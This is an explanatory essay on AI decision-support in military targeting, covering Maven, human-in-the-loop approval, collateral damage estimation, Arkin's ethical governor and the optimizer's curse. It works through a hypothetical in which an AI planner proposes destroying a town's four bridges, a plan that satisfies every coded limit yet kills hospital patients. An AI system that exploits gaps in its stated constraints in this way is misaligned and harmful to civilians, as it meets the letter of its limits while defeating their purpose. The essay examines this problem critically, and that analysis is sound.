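# Human oversight of AI-selected military strikes, and AI plans that meet stated moral limits yet cause harm

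## How AI helps choose a military strike, and what AlphaGo's move 37 suggests

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, with which weapon and when. For most of its history, staff did this work by studying photographs, keeping lists, consulting lawyers and writing orders. Over the past decade, armed forces have increasingly used AI decision-support systems, which are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a human to accept or reject. The US military's main system, the Maven Smart System, was built by the company Palantir and grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017. Israel and Ukraine have used similar systems in their wars.

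The arrangement depends on the person who accepts or rejects each proposal. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). How serious that worry is depends on how much people and software have decided before a proposal reaches the approving officer.

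### From sensor to damage report

Planners distinguish deliberate targets, which they identify and locate days or weeks ahead, from dynamic targets, which turn up during operations and get much less preparation (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, 2026). Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, follows a fictional dynamic strike in its interactive account *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*. Airwars wrote it to show how things go wrong, so its analyst runs into more problems than usual, but the order of tasks is close to the one in military accounts.

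Choosing a strike begins with detection. In the story, an algorithm scans satellite images of an enemy town for changes and flags twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Maven similarly uses computer vision to put yellow boxes around possible targets in live satellite or drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 data sources in 2024. People then review the labels, but they could not do the first sift by hand. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

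Next, someone has to identify the object or person in the box. In the Airwars story, a phone enters the community centre's perimeter and sends a text message. Software translates the message, finds the words "launching soon", matches the phone to a 30-year-old man and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, enough for the system to class him as an enemy fighter. An analyst must confirm or reject that classification. The analyst does not speak the dialect, the duty translator is unavailable, and because the threat counts as imminent, there are only three minutes to read the evidence. The analyst skips some of it and confirms. A human has made the decision, but it is unclear what the human review added. Real checks can be stronger. Tollast and colleagues note that targeting staff may want a second sensor to confirm what an intercepted signal suggests, since an enemy can plant false signals,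 but other units compete for the same sensors.

In Maven, a user can turn a detection into a nominated target with a few mouse clicks ("left click, right click, left click", as the Pentagon's AI chief put it, quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*). The system can also list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Staff officers still have to fit those rankings to the commander's aims and check them against the no-strike list, which covers places such as schools. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how US air planners have kept such lists in spreadsheets and slides, and how copies at different headquarters came to differ. An officer with an old copy can plan an attack on a site that a colleague has already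 moved to the no-strike list. A shared database prevents that error, but a wrong entry in it is wrong for everyone who uses it.

The next step is the review for legality and civilian harm. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) outlines US planning, in which a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of possible strikes. Planners estimate civilian harm with official tools. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, explains that these tools rely on data about how a weapon does damage, how vulnerable the target is and how accurately the weapon is delivered. In British practice, planners must quantify and reduce the risk to civilians, and someone with the proper authority must then accept the remaining risk. The public record is least clear about how much of this step AI now performs. Developers can build civilian-protection tools into targeting software,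 but Tollast and colleagues found it unclear when or whether armed forces use them.

The estimate depends on the weapon, so in practice planners alternate between this review and the choice of weapon. Maven ranks the available aircraft or other strike units by time to target, distance and fuel. It also generates courses of action, which are proposed plans that specify which forces do what, where, when and with which weapons. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI can reliably match weapons to targets without experienced officers. They are much more hopeful about the next task, allocating a limited number of aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers across hundreds of targets. That work is now part of a 72-hour planning cycle, and it resembles the routing problems that parcel companies solve by algorithm every day. Such an algorithm is an optimiser, a system that searches many options for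 the one that scores highest on a stated measure. This is probably the step where a machine's plan could differ most from anything an officer would have drawn up.

Defense One reports that US policy still requires humans to select all targets. What that selection involves varies. Once a person approves, Maven can send the target and the fire order directly to an artillery unit. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan draws on conversations with Palantir in May 2026 to describe a chain in which a human approves the target and the software connects everything from sensor to weapon. In one example, a pilot only had to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. Palantir says each military decides how much to automate, within the law.

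After the attack, drones and satellites record the result, and analysts judge whether it achieved its purpose. Software also does more at this stage than it used to. Klare reports that it can review damage assessments and produce new target lists within minutes, and the staff then begin the process again.

The largest change so far is in the volume of targeting. Using Maven, about 20 people in a US Army corps did targeting work that had occupied about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to CSIS, the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in February 2026, or about one every minute and a half. That rate does not show how long each target was reviewed, because officers work in parallel and the campaign drew on decades of accumulated data. But it suggests that for many targets, any careful review came long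 before the final approval, and that whoever gave the approval relied on that review.

### In, on and off the loop

Maven is not an autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines as a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives examples. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself. Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and it can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator.

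The usual terms describe the human's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human off the loop, nobody is involved after activation. The philosopher Simpson uses the terms in roughly this way in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, and they correspond loosely to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous". The same machine can fit more than one category. Anduril's Altius drone can run a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator on the loop. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop.

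An officer who approves a strike in Maven is "in the loop", and so is the analyst with three minutes and no translator. The term means that someone must approve the strike, regardless of how much that person understands or could find out. It also applies to weapons, while much of the selection now happens before anyone has assigned a weapon. For example, a pilot who drops an ordinary guided bomb on a building that software found, ranked and scheduled is not using an autonomous weapon. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the Pentagon's categories would put AI agents that draft whole plans.

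### Move 37

An example from the board game Go illustrates the worry about machine-made plans. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. A player has around 250 possible moves at a typical turn and a game lasts around 150 turns, which makes about 10<sup>360</sup> possible games, far too many for a computer to check. AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, combined a search with two neural networks. As Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* explains, one network proposed moves and the other predicted the winner, so the search could concentrate on promising sequences of moves. In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four of them.

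Move 37 of the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line. AlphaGo placed its stone diagonally against one of Lee's, on the side facing the centre, five lines in from the edge. Players often make shoulder hits, but closer to the edge. On the fifth line, the move seems to give the opponent too much territory along the side. One commentator called it "totally unthinkable". Fan Hui, the European champion, who was judging the match and had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo a few months earlier, recalled his reaction: "It's just bad; we don't know why; it's just bad." Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and is hardly neutral, but Lee was impressed too. He had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated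 probabilities, but after this move he called it creative. Simpson adds that some observers thought the game was balanced for a good while afterwards. The view that move 37 decided the game came from later analysis.

AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. That figure measures how rare the move was among people, not how good it was, and most moves that rare are presumably rare because they lose. Humans also find good moves that are this rare. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which DeepMind gives the same odds, helped him to his only win.

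AlphaGo could find such a move because of how it trained. It started from the games of human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, reinforcing whatever won. Over that many games, it could try moves that human players had long dismissed and discover the positions in which they worked. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played itself 4.9 million times and then beat the original 100–0.

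AlphaGo also had a single measure of success, the probability of winning, regardless of the margin. In Simpson's example, it chooses a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a crushing one. Human players like a big lead, partly because they enjoy it and partly because it usually means the game is safe. For them the lead is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. AlphaGo didn't need the proxy because its designers could write down the real goal.

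### From the board to the battlefield

Simpson expects military planning systems to show the same "unpredictable brilliance" and thinks much of their value will come from it. He imagines a system that recommends sending a tank into a town where any officer would send infantry. The system may have calculated that enemy infantry are unlikely to be nearby and that a fast tank could take a bridge before the defenders dig in, but the commander may see only a strange recommendation. Simulated dogfights provide some evidence closer to war than a board game. In one series, AI beat a human-controlled fighter 5–0, making heavy use of head-on gun attacks. Human pilots avoid these attacks, and their training forbids them, because the risk of collision is so high. The AI faced no risk of death, and Simpson leaves open how well the result predicts real combat.

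This evidence does not show that a strike plan has already included a move like move 37. Public accounts of Maven describe sorting, matching and drafting, and they contain no evidence of a planner trained the way AlphaGo was. The comparison applies more to what planning tools could become than to what officers used against Iran.

The comparison with Go is limited because war has no complete definition of winning. The rules of Go provide one, so a strange move that wins is a good move, and move 37 caused no harm that the score left out. Tollast and colleagues argue that the political, cultural and legal considerations behind a military decision "become brittle when quantified", and they quote a British planning slide that sets the goal of "XX targets in XX time". Even a single word of an order can mean more than its obvious measure captures. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, written by a retired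 US Army targeting officer for the Modern War Institute, explains that to "destroy" a target means both wrecking it and leaving it unable to do its main job for the rest of the mission.

Suppose planners ask an optimiser to disable a headquarters while keeping expected civilian deaths from the blast below a set number. Bombing an unstaffed substation at night might satisfy both conditions, with almost no expected deaths from the blast. If a hospital draws its power from the same substation, the calculation leaves out the harm to its patients because it counts only blast deaths. An experienced officer might well think of the hospital when drawing up the plan, but it is less certain that the same officer would think of it when approving the fortieth plan of the shift.

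AlphaGo also practised on the real game, because a computer can simulate Go exactly. No perfect simulator of war exists. As Simpson observes, nobody in training fights the actual enemy, who adapts once the fighting starts. A plan that wins in simulation may win only because the simulation is wrong. AI has beaten strong human players at poker and the team video game Dota 2, which both hide much of the game from players, so hidden information alone is not the obstacle. But like Go, those games have fixed rules that a programmer can copy exactly.

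Nobody had to approve AlphaGo's move 37 in Seoul. A person placed the stone where the screen indicated. If Fan Hui had been able to veto the move, he probably would have, and AlphaGo would have lost its most famous move. A military commander can veto an AI's plan. Rejecting every strange plan would lose the advantage the system was bought to provide, but approving strange plans means trusting a measure that may have left out a hospital. Simpson concludes that responsibility will move from commanders towards the institutions that authorise such systems, though other answers are possible.

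Two questions are central to what follows. Can the human who approves an AI-selected strike exercise real moral judgment over it? Can a system that searches for the best plan find one that meets every written limit and still does serious harm?

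## How moral and legal limits are written into targeting

An optimiser accounts only for the limits that someone has written down. In targeting, those limits begin with the law of war, and staff officers apply them through lists, estimates, thresholds and orders. These tools turn moral demands into something a headquarters can look up or calculate, but each loses part of the original demand.

### What the law requires

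The law places three main requirements on anyone who plans an attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or their property. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, so a lawful attack may still kill civilians. The duty to take feasible precautions requires attackers to do what is practically possible to avoid or reduce that harm, such as verifying the target, choosing a smaller weapon or waiting for a quieter hour. All three appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified it but has written the same requirements into its own rules.

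Distinction is the easiest of these limits to turn into a check, provided the attacker knows what the target is. Proportionality is much harder, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit and no treaty puts a number on "excessive". Proportionality also depends on what planners expected, not on what happened.

Lawyers disagree about how far ahead planners must look. Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, planners should consider deaths expected very soon after an attack because it cuts power to a hospital, but they need not consider remote harm. The manual gives no number of days after which harm counts as remote.

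### No-strike lists and rules of engagement

No-strike lists mainly help attackers follow the principle of distinction, although commanders also use them to avoid angering allies and local people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes American practice in detail. It puts hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps and dams in a more sensitive category than homes, markets and electricity substations.

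A site can lose its protection. For example, if the enemy stores weapons in a school, the school becomes a lawful target and a senior commander can remove it from the list of protected sites. Other sites, such as power grids, serve both soldiers and civilians. For these "dual-use" sites, commanders decide which use is the main one and whether to attack.

The list treats each place separately, so it can protect a hospital while the substation that powers it becomes a lawful target.

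Rules of engagement are orders that set when troops may use force, against what and with whose approval. They reflect the political leadership's choices as well as the law, and can be stricter than the law. In US practice they determine whether a unit may attack dual-use sites and how many civilian casualties a local commander may accept. Much of their content concerns who decides, so a strike that complies has the right person's approval, but that person may not have weighed it carefully.

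### Estimating civilian casualties

Collateral damage is unintended harm to civilians and their property. American planners estimate it before a strike using up to five levels of analysis, stopping at the first that gives a "low" result.

The analyst first confirms that someone has positively identified the target and that the rules allow an attack on it, and checks whether civilians also use it. The analyst then draws a hazard area around the target, with a radius wide enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. If no civilian building or protected site lies inside, the risk is low and the strike can go ahead without restrictions. Otherwise, the analyst tries again with the smaller radii for precision weapons, then with the radius for a particular weapon and fuze. At these levels, a person standing in the open at the edge of the area should have less than a 10% chance of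 a serious wound. The fourth level assumes a bomb that explodes underground or inside the target, where soil or walls absorb the fragments.

If civilians are still at risk, or if the target is dual-use, the analyst calculates a casualty estimate:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending mostly on how close the building is to the explosion. Suppose a block of flats has four floors, each 100 by 50 feet, and a quarter of the building lies in the outer part of the hazard area. The affected floor area is 5,000 square feet. If the population tables give eight people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day, the estimate is 5 × 8 × 0.25 = 10 casualties at night. By day it is 2.5, which the analyst rounds up to 3.

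This procedure is a good tool for precautions because it pushes planners to choose a smaller weapon, a fuze that detonates deeper, or a time when fewer civilians are nearby. For proportionality, it supplies only one side of the comparison, expected civilian harm, because it does not measure military advantage. Armed forces acknowledge this limit. The Joint Chiefs warn commanders against treating the figures as "ground truth", and France's joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014) presents the method as an aid to decisions rather than a restriction.

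The estimate leaves out weapons that malfunction, secondary explosions such as those from a hidden ammunition store, and passing cars and pedestrians that planners cannot predict. More importantly, it depends on the staff having identified the target correctly. The Joint Chiefs report in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets, so a more accurate estimate would not have prevented them.

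The formula accounts for only some indirect harm. Specialists model toxic clouds and floods from broken dams, and analysts add those casualties to the total. But the formula has no term for patients in a hospital that loses power, deaths from dirty water months later, or families who flee and cannot return. The Joint Chiefs knew that effects can spread this way. In the same document, they told planners of cyberattacks to look for "second and higher order effects" on shared networks, though there was no common method for estimating them.

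It is also hard to know how accurate the estimates are. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that studies in 2010 and 2018 called for checking the method against the actual results of strikes. The Pentagon says it routinely updates the method with analysis of past strikes.

People can look for what a formula omits, and the Pentagon had built a programme to reduce civilian harm, but Defense One (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth largely eliminated it. Central Command leaders had defended the work in a memo, writing that it "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal". The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's watchdog found the department had not fully implemented any of the required measures.

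### Civilian casualty thresholds

A civilian casualty threshold is a number of expected civilian deaths above which commanders need higher approval or may not strike. The American version, the "noncombatant casualty cutoff value", counted casualties. With a cutoff of five, the estimates for the block of flats would restrict the strike to daytime ("day attack only"). With three expected casualties, the strike would then count as "low". If the estimate exceeded the cutoff at every hour, the decision would go to the defense secretary or the president, unless they had delegated it.

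The threshold is a proxy for proportionality, but it leaves out military advantage. Three casualties may be excessive for a minor fuel dump and acceptable for a missile launcher about to fire on a city, yet both strikes pass a cutoff of five. The threshold also applies to each strike separately. A hundred strikes with four expected casualties each would all pass, and together they would be expected to cause 400 casualties.

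The United States removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told Defense Daily that such a number is a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about which casualties are acceptable. That seems right, but officers may come to treat the number as an allowance. Thresholds reported in Gaza have made this concern more pressing.

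### Arkin's ethical governor

All these tools depend on people, who can ignore them. Starting in 2007, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech funded by the US Army, worked on building the limits into the weapon. He called his design an "ethical governor", after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast.

The governor is software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. It withholds permission by default, and for each proposed attack it checks the available evidence against two sets of coded constraints. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a single violation blocks the attack. Obligations come from the mission, for example to attack a certain kind of vehicle in a certain zone, and the robot may not fire without one. If the proposal passes, the governor searches combinations of weapon, aiming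 pattern and release point for one that is likely to destroy the target while keeping civilian harm within a limit set by the target's military importance. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan demonstrated a prototype governor in simulation in 2009. In one scenario, based on a real incident in Afghanistan, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocked the strike because a coded rule protected cemeteries. The demonstration shows that the logic works when the software is given the facts, in this case which people were fighters and where the cemetery was. Establishing those facts is often the hardest part on a battlefield.

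Arkin's best argument for such a machine is that the soldiers it would replace sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger, revenge or exhaustion. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about a tenth reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property needlessly. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat them. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb. A robot has no life to protect, so it can let the car come close enough to find out. Arkin thought machines, though imperfect, could eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, and that if they did, there would be a moral case for using them.

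This is a serious argument, and critics don't answer it by comparing robots with an ideal soldier. But the survey shows only that soldiers behave badly. It contains no evidence that robots would behave better, and it doesn't count the times when pity stopped a soldier from firing. The argument is also weaker for planning staff than for troops at a checkpoint, because an officer approving targets in a distant headquarters rarely fears for their life. And if most accidents begin with a misidentified target, a machine with the same wrong data will make the same mistake, even without fear.

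### Whether software can judge proportionality

The main objection to such designs is that proportionality calls for judgment and has no agreed formula. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would give the same relative weight to civilian harm and military advantage. It settled on the standard of a "reasonable military commander", which provides no calculation. In Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, writers who have served in military operations likewise accept that how people strike this balance "inevitably reflects their perspective".

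Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality or collateral damage estimation into military systems, and that doing so is arguably not technically possible. The claim about technical possibility is too strong for collateral damage estimation, since analysts already produce such estimates with tables, a short formula and automated tools. It is much more convincing for judging whether the estimated harm is excessive.

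Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the machine does not have to make that decision. The military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher argued in 2013 that people could set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target in advance, and commanders could adjust it as the battle changed. The machine would only apply the limit. They could add that human commanders have no formula either, and the law still expects them to decide.

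This reply works fairly well where little changes, such as with tanks in an empty desert. It works less well in a city, because a target's value changes with the situation. A tank in a repair yard matters less than the same tank an hour before it breaks through a defensive line. Someone has to keep revising the limits, and that person then makes the proportionality judgment, perhaps without seeing any particular attack. In practice, the limit would be a casualty threshold with a separate value for each type of target.

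### Measuring ethical difficulty: ASIMOV

The ASIMOV programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, develops tests of how ethically difficult a military task is and how well an autonomous system performs it. It does not build weapons or program ethics into them. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, including one for the University of New South Wales. The programme was to run for 24 months, according to Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*. One contractor, CoVar, spoke of "a new mathematics of ethics" in an announcement by its partner Duality, but DARPA's programme manager said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

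In May 2026, a DARPA-funded team that included the contractor Kitware published detailed results in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). The team broke down the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into 135 things that a simulator can record. Each gets a difficulty score from 0 to 100. In their example for recognising vehicles, the score depends on rain, fog, altitude and time of day, which make a vehicle harder to see but have little bearing on whether it would be right to destroy it.

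Diller and colleagues' trial addressed the moral problem more directly. A simulated drone searched for targets such as a mobile radar in 215 configurations, with varying numbers of civilians at varying distances. The drone usually recognised what it saw and completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy settings. The team concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely, although it would have looked ready if they had tested only mission success.

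The scoring can also rate a drone higher for doing worse. In a worked example, a drone passes three tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80 and receives the lowest of these, 30, as its score. If it fails the easiest test, that test drops out and the score rises to 50. A buyer who looked only at the score would choose the drone that failed a test, but a separate confidence figure falls from 100% to about 66%, so a careful reader would notice the failure.

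In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose using ethical measures to guide the search for plans. They argue that people cannot judge every choice in a very large number of simulated scenarios. Instead, people would design the ethical measures, software would set the weight of each one, and people would then choose among a few finished plans. The weights depend on how much a measure varies. If casualties stay high in every scenario, they write, casualties contribute less to the decision and should get less weight.

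There is some logic to this, because a measure that is the same for every plan cannot help anyone choose between them. But if casualties are high under every plan, that may be the best reason to reject them all. Akay and colleagues assume that a commander has already approved measures whose scale reflects their moral importance, so they don't address how to develop such measures, which is the hardest part of the problem.

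### A plan that passes every check

Suppose an enemy brigade gets its supplies from a depot in a town of 80,000 people. The town is on a river island with four road bridges. A commander asks a planning system to cut off the depot for three weeks without hitting any protected site, and with no more than five expected civilian casualties per strike. The system proposes destroying one bridge a night for four nights, at three in the morning.

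| Check | Result | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | The brigade uses all four bridges, so each is a military target | How much civilians depend on them |
| No-strike list | The listed categories do not include road bridges, and no bomb hits the hospital or the waterworks | What the hospital and the waterworks need from the mainland |
| Casualty estimate | Nobody lives in the hazard areas, so the estimate is zero for each bridge | Passing cars, and all harm away from the blast |
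| Casualty threshold | Zero is below five on each night | The combined effect of the four strikes |
| Rules of engagement | The local commander may approve each strike | Any duty to review the four strikes together |

The plan includes sensible precautions, such as striking bridges at three in the morning, when few people are on them. But the town's food, medicines and the fuel for its hospital and waterworks all arrive by lorry. Ten days after the last strike, the hospital's generators stop, and the taps run dry soon after. Patients on dialysis and ventilators die first. Others die later from dirty water, and thousands leave by boat. Anyone who knew where the lorries came from could have predicted most of this.

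The fourth strike did most of the harm because it destroyed the town's last bridge. Each of the four strikes had a casualty estimate of zero, so adding the estimates together would not have revealed the problem. The plan was allowed because the estimates cover only people near the explosion, not what everyone else loses when the last bridge falls.

The law might still stop it. The final question in the Joint Chiefs' procedure is whether the collateral effects are excessive, and a commander who knew about the lorries could answer yes. Arkin's governor would block the fourth strike only if someone had coded a rule such as "leave one bridge standing", which is easy to write once someone has thought of it.

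In *An Ethically Assisted Future*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Robinson proposes an AI "ethical assistant" that would compare a plan's near-, medium- and long-term effects with a country's stated values. It could prompt planners to ask what happens to the town in the second week. To answer, it would need data showing that the hospital's fuel comes over the bridges, which none of the standard checks requires anyone to record.

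## Why a search for the best plan can favour harmful ones

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned about machines that learn. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and thought armed forces might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its survival.

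Wiener also doubted that people could intervene in time. A machine can finish its task before anyone understands its method, so human criticism may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". To show how granting a request literally can cause harm, Wiener retold the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

A story like this shows that a wish can go wrong, but not how often this happens. Since then, statisticians and computer scientists have identified some conditions under which a search for the best option tends to pick a bad one. In the simplest case, this happens even when the goal is right.

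### A hundred plans and one limit

Suppose a rule allows only plans with at most five estimated civilian deaths. A planning system proposes several plans, each of which would actually kill ten civilians. The estimates are right on average, but their errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of three deaths, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between seven and thirteen.

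A plan passes only if its estimate is at least five deaths too low, which is 1.67 standard deviations. The chance of that is 4.8%, so if the staff draw up a single plan, the rule will probably stop it. With *n* plans, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.048)<sup>*n*</sup>

This comes to 39% for ten plans and 99% for a hundred. The figure rises only because the system tries more plans. The rule and the quality of the estimates stay the same, and each plan is as deadly as before.

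Plans that pass will have an average estimate of 3.8 deaths, so the officer who sees one will not find it borderline either. Estimates can be right on average across all plans and still be badly wrong across those that pass, because a plan is more likely to pass when its deaths are underestimated. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes the same effect in AI systems that test changes to themselves and keep the ones that seem to help. The test results overstate the benefit of the changes kept, and the overstatement is worse when most of the proposed changes are harmful.

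The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so that a low estimate for one plan tells you nothing about the next. Real estimates share population tables, maps and a formula, so their errors will often go in the same direction. The chance that at least one ten-death plan passes then falls:

| Plans considered | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
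|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 39% | 24% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 99% | 55% | 4.8% |

When the estimates for different plans share the same errors, a harmful plan is less likely to pass by mistake, but the mistake is harder to catch. If a population table omits the refugees who moved into a district last month, every plan for that district looks safe, and anyone who checks the result against the same table will reach the same wrong conclusion.

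The example is also pessimistic, because it contains no safe plan. Suppose instead that ten of the hundred plans would kill two people each and the other ninety would kill ten each. With independent errors, about eight of the safer plans and four of the deadlier ones pass, so about a third of the passing plans are deadlier ones. If the system picks the passing plan with the lowest estimated deaths, it will nearly always pick a safer one. If it picks the one with the highest military score, and that score is unrelated to civilian deaths, it has about a one in three chance of picking a deadlier plan, or a higher chance if deadlier plans tend to score better. A civilian casualty threshold encourages the second method, because it gives a plan no credit for an estimate further below the limit.

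### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the general effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates have no bias. An option comes top partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happens to be too high.

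The more options there are, the greater the expected disappointment. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, calculate that for options of equal true value it is 0.56 standard deviations with two options and 1.74 with fifteen. It is smaller when true values differ, since the best option can then rank first because it is better. But the reduction is less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (2007) raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart.

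The winner's curse also makes a search less likely to choose the option that people have estimated most accurately. In an example from *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), ten bidders compete for an item worth the same to all of them, and one bidder knows exactly what it is worth. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Likewise, if ten plans are equally deadly and the staff have estimated one of them perfectly, that plan will look the safest only if they overestimate the deaths from all nine others. A search for the safest plan therefore tends to choose one whose effects the staff understand poorly.

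The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse makes the estimate of a decision's outcome over-optimistic, but the decision itself may be fine. If a commander must carry out one of ten plans, and the estimates are equally reliable, the plan with the lowest estimated deaths is still the best bet. But a casualty limit compares a plan's estimated deaths with a fixed number, and the result can determine whether the strike happens at all. An estimate that is too low can then turn a decision to wait into a decision to attack.

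Some evidence suggests that the effect is large in real decisions, although it comes from public works. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied 5,610 decisions on transport infrastructure projects between 2000 and 2014, which together ran $2.77 billion over their estimated costs. The study attributed about 76% of the overrun to choosing whichever option looked cheapest, and only about 24% to a general tendency to underestimate costs, although people often blame such overruns on optimism or deliberate lowballing.

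### When the score leaves out a cost

In these examples, the estimate measures the right thing with some error, but a score can also leave out a cost. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020), in *An unethical optimization principle*, studied this problem for companies that use AI to look for profitable strategies. In one of their examples, a British newspaper reported in 2018 that several car insurers' quotes went up when an invented customer was called Mohammed Smith instead of John Smith, with every other detail the same. Software might rate such pricing as profitable if its score leaves out the fines, lawsuits and lost customers that may follow.

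They write the true return from a strategy as

*T* = *A* − *C* + *Q*

where *A* is the apparent return, which the AI maximises, *C* is the cost of later penalties, which the AI leaves out, and *Q* covers all other errors in the prediction. They call a strategy unethical if *C* is greater than zero.

Suppose ethical and unethical strategies are equally good on average once penalties are counted. If the AI leaves out the penalties, the unethical strategies will look better on average, by the size of the average penalty. Their apparent returns will usually vary more too, because the omitted penalties differ from one strategy to the next. Both differences help unethical strategies reach the top of the ranking.

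Beale and colleagues measure the effect with an odds ratio. If η is the share of all available strategies that are unethical, and *p* is the chance that the AI chooses one of them, the ratio is

Υ = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

An odds ratio of 1 means that the AI is no more likely to choose an unethical strategy than someone picking at random. If 5% of strategies are unethical, the odds of picking one at random are 1 to 19. A hypothetical odds ratio of 10 raises them to 10 to 19, a chance of about 35%, so a small share of unethical strategies can become a large risk.

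The size of the ratio depends on the tails of the distribution of apparent returns, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare. In a thin-tailed distribution such as the normal, they become rare extremely fast, so a small advantage matters more at higher scores. A strategy with an advantage of half a standard deviation is about three times as likely as an ordinary one to score above 2, about seven times as likely to score above 4, and about twelve times as likely to score above 5. A longer search usually produces a higher winning score, so the advantage matters more. As the number of strategies grows without limit, the chance that the winner is unethical approaches 1, even if unethical strategies are a small share of the total.

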